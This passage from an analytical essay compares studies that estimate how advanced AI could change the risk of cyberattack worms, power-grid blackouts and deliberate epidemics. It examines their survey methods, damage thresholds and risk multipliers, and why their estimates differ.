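| Expected damage from all such worms in 2026, baseline | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| Expected damage from all such worms in 2026, with the assumed AI | $67 billion | $33 billion |

Halstead and Righetti summarise these answers as a three- to fivefold rise in risk, but they don't believe the baseline damage figures. Only two worms since 2009 have caused at least $1 billion of damage. That implies an average of about $1 billion a year, a tenth or less of what the respondents estimated. The baseline matters when converting the multiplier into money, because a fourfold rise adds $3 billion a year if the baseline is $1 billion and $45 billion if it is $15 billion.

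The sample was also very small. Twenty-one people answered the first round, eight of them cybersecurity experts, and seventeen answered the second, four of them experts. Halstead and Righetti chose them partly because they were easy to reach. The medians for the overall risk were fairly close together, but respondents disagreed about how capable mid-level attackers are and how willing states would be to attack. People can therefore give similar totals while expecting the attacks to come from different kinds of attackers, and a safeguard that stops lone hackers would reduce the risk much more under some respondents' estimates than under others'.

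### What safeguards might remove

The respondents compared open release with two alternatives. In one, the company keeps the model on its own servers, trains it to refuse dangerous requests and defends it against attempts to bypass the refusals. In the other, the company does this for four months while selected defenders use an unrestricted version to find and fix flaws. After that, anyone can download the model.

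The median expert and the median superforecaster thought either policy would reduce the risk, but respondents disagreed widely about how much. They generally expected refusals to stop less skilled attackers but not the most capable, who might steal the model. Several doubted that four months would give defenders enough time, or thought the eventual open release would undo much of the benefit.

The three- to fivefold rise therefore applies to an open model with no safeguards, and is an overestimate for a model whose safeguards work even moderately well. Righetti's bioterrorism figures also leave out new safeguards, so a developer can use them to estimate the benefit of adding one. If a safeguard prevented half of the 12,000 extra expected deaths a year in Righetti's model, the developer could weigh those 6,000 deaths against the legitimate research the safeguard would block.

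### Forecasts that came due early

Halstead and Righetti also asked the experts and superforecasters when AI would reach the assumed level. Their summary gives median answers of 2031 for the experts and 2029 for the superforecasters, though a later chapter puts both a year later. Both groups answered before Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos in April 2026. Mythos was far better than earlier models at turning software flaws into working attacks, and by the time the study came out in July, Halstead and Righetti thought the forecasts looked conservative. They found it hard to rule out that a model as capable as Mythos, if released openly without safeguards, would already meet their condition.

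They were careful not to say it had been met. Anthropic had initially given Mythos only to about 150 vetted organisations, and the attacks it produced in tests came from expert teams with large computing budgets. Nobody had measured what a moderately skilled hacker could do with it in three months. None of the attacks Anthropic had reported met every part of their definition.

Forecasters overestimated how much AI would help novices in a laboratory in 2025, and apparently underestimated how soon it would help hackers. An assessor can't correct both errors by adjusting every forecast in the same direction. The difference fits the evidence that physical work slows progress in biology, but two surveys are too few to establish a pattern. A badly timed forecast does limited damage to a risk model that assumes a capability, because the estimate of harm still applies when the capability arrives.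 However, the developer may have less time to prepare than planned.

### Starting from $100 billion

*Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, another July 2026 study listed on GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page, by Matthew van der Merwe, works in the opposite direction. It starts with $100 billion of economic damage and identifies what an attack would have to do to cause it, which is to black out around 100 million people for roughly a week. That is about $140 of damage per person per day.

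The study estimates that the required disruption is about ten thousand times the largest on record from a cyberattack on a power grid. If disruption is the number of people affected multiplied by the number of days, that record would be equivalent to about 70,000 people losing power for one day.

The study found no single narrow technical bottleneck. The main constraint seems to be the organisation needed to combine many different skills against dozens or hundreds of targets. This is the reverse of the finding about worms, so a model that became excellent at writing exploits might remove the main obstacle to a worm while leaving a $100 billion blackout nearly as hard to cause as before.

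GovAI concludes that this scenario is a poor reason to adopt costly safeguards specific to it. AI that enabled less skilled attackers to cause such a blackout would probably pose more serious risks in other areas, so a developer would already have reason to act. The most capable states may be able to mount the attack without AI. Fear of retaliation or escalation seems to deter them outside wartime, and it is unclear how much an easier attack would change that.

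These barriers don't make the grid safe from smaller attacks. The study finds that $10 billion of damage looks qualitatively easier to cause, and suggests that a threshold at that level may be more useful. Working backwards from the damage can therefore show that a threshold is in the wrong place, which a developer wouldn't learn from testing models against it. But this method doesn't produce a probability, so it can't show how much AI would raise the risk at either level.

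### What a damage threshold measures

The choice between $10 billion and $100 billion matters because existing thresholds range from $1 billion of property damage in SB 53 to "hundreds of billions" in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Halstead and Righetti treat OpenAI's figure as $100 billion, although a literal reading would be at least $200 billion. They estimate that NotPetya caused $10 billion of damage, which is ten times the SB 53 amount but a tenth of $100 billion. A developer using the $100 billion threshold could therefore decide that a repeat of NotPetya, one of the most costly cyberattacks in history, would not count as severe harm.

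The $100 billion figure is the damage from a single attack in the power-grid study but an annual average in the bioterrorism study. Righetti gets the annual figure by multiplying 12,000 extra expected deaths a year by $8.75 million, the value the US government's emergency agency uses for preventing one death. By comparison, a 1% annual chance of a $100 billion blackout would mean an expected loss of only $1 billion a year.

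Righetti concludes that the assumed AI would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. But that definition specifies how bad an outcome must be, not how likely. Every epidemic in Righetti's model kills more than 10,000 people, so each one would count as severe with or without AI. The assumed AI raises the annual chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%. OpenAI has not said what chance it would tolerate, and converting the deaths into dollars doesn't settle that.

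Righetti thinks tens of thousands of expected deaths a year would justify specific safeguards, but that they should also be compared with other public health priorities, such as preventing natural pandemics. This conclusion is sensitive to where the estimate falls in its range, since the assumed AI could lead to anywhere from about 1,200 to about 305,000 expected deaths a year.

### Why the multipliers differ

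The studies appear to disagree about how much a gain in capability matters. Righetti finds a sevenfold increase in risk, the forecasters of outbreaks a little more than twofold, and the worm study three- to fivefold. But they assume different gains and count different harms:

| Study | What it assumes AI can do | What it counts | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | Raises science graduates' laboratory success from 1% to 11%, and helps with planning | Epidemics that one to five people start deliberately, with over 10,000 deaths | 0.15% to 1.0% a year |
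| Parry and colleagues | Raises novices' success at three laboratory tasks from 5% to 25% | Any outbreak that people cause, including by accident, with 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 0.3% to 0.7% in 2028 |
| Halstead and Righetti | Lets a quarter of moderately skilled hackers write the most powerful exploits | Economic damage from worms | Three- to fivefold |
| GovAI's power-grid study | Nothing specific; starts from the damage | One attack causing $100 billion of damage | No estimate |

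The gains are unequal. Righetti's science graduates become eleven times as likely to succeed in the laboratory, while the novices in the survey become five times as likely to succeed. The novices' tasks also cover only part of the work that Righetti's graduates must do. For the hackers, Halstead and Righetti specify the success rate with AI but not a starting rate, so each respondent had to supply one.

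The studies also treat willingness differently. Righetti assumes that twice as many people outside biology would try if their odds of success were better. Halstead and Righetti's formula keeps willingness the same with and without the assumed AI. It also counts only whether at least one member of each class would attack, so ten willing hackers raise the result no more than one does. Halstead and Righetti say in a footnote that a separate figure for the number of attackers might have been better. Parry and colleagues let respondents decide whether willingness would change.

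Even within one model, the multiplier for expected deaths can be much larger than the multiplier for the chance of an epidemic. When Righetti adds AI help with identifying more dangerous viruses to the other two kinds of help, the annual chance of an epidemic rises to 1.3%, about nine times the baseline. Expected deaths rise to 52,000, or 26 times the baseline, because the epidemics are deadlier.

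The biological estimates look much closer when compared by difference instead of ratio. Righetti's figures add about 0.85 percentage points to the annual chance of an epidemic, the reviewers' figures add 0.5, and the outbreak forecasts add 0.4. Part of this similarity is luck, since the events are defined differently and every estimate has a wide range, but it shows that much of the apparent disagreement comes from the baselines. Applying Righetti's sevenfold increase to the forecasters' baseline of 0.3% would give 2.1%, three times their own estimate, because it would also multiply the risk of accidents in professional laboratories. Better coaching for novices would do little to change that risk.
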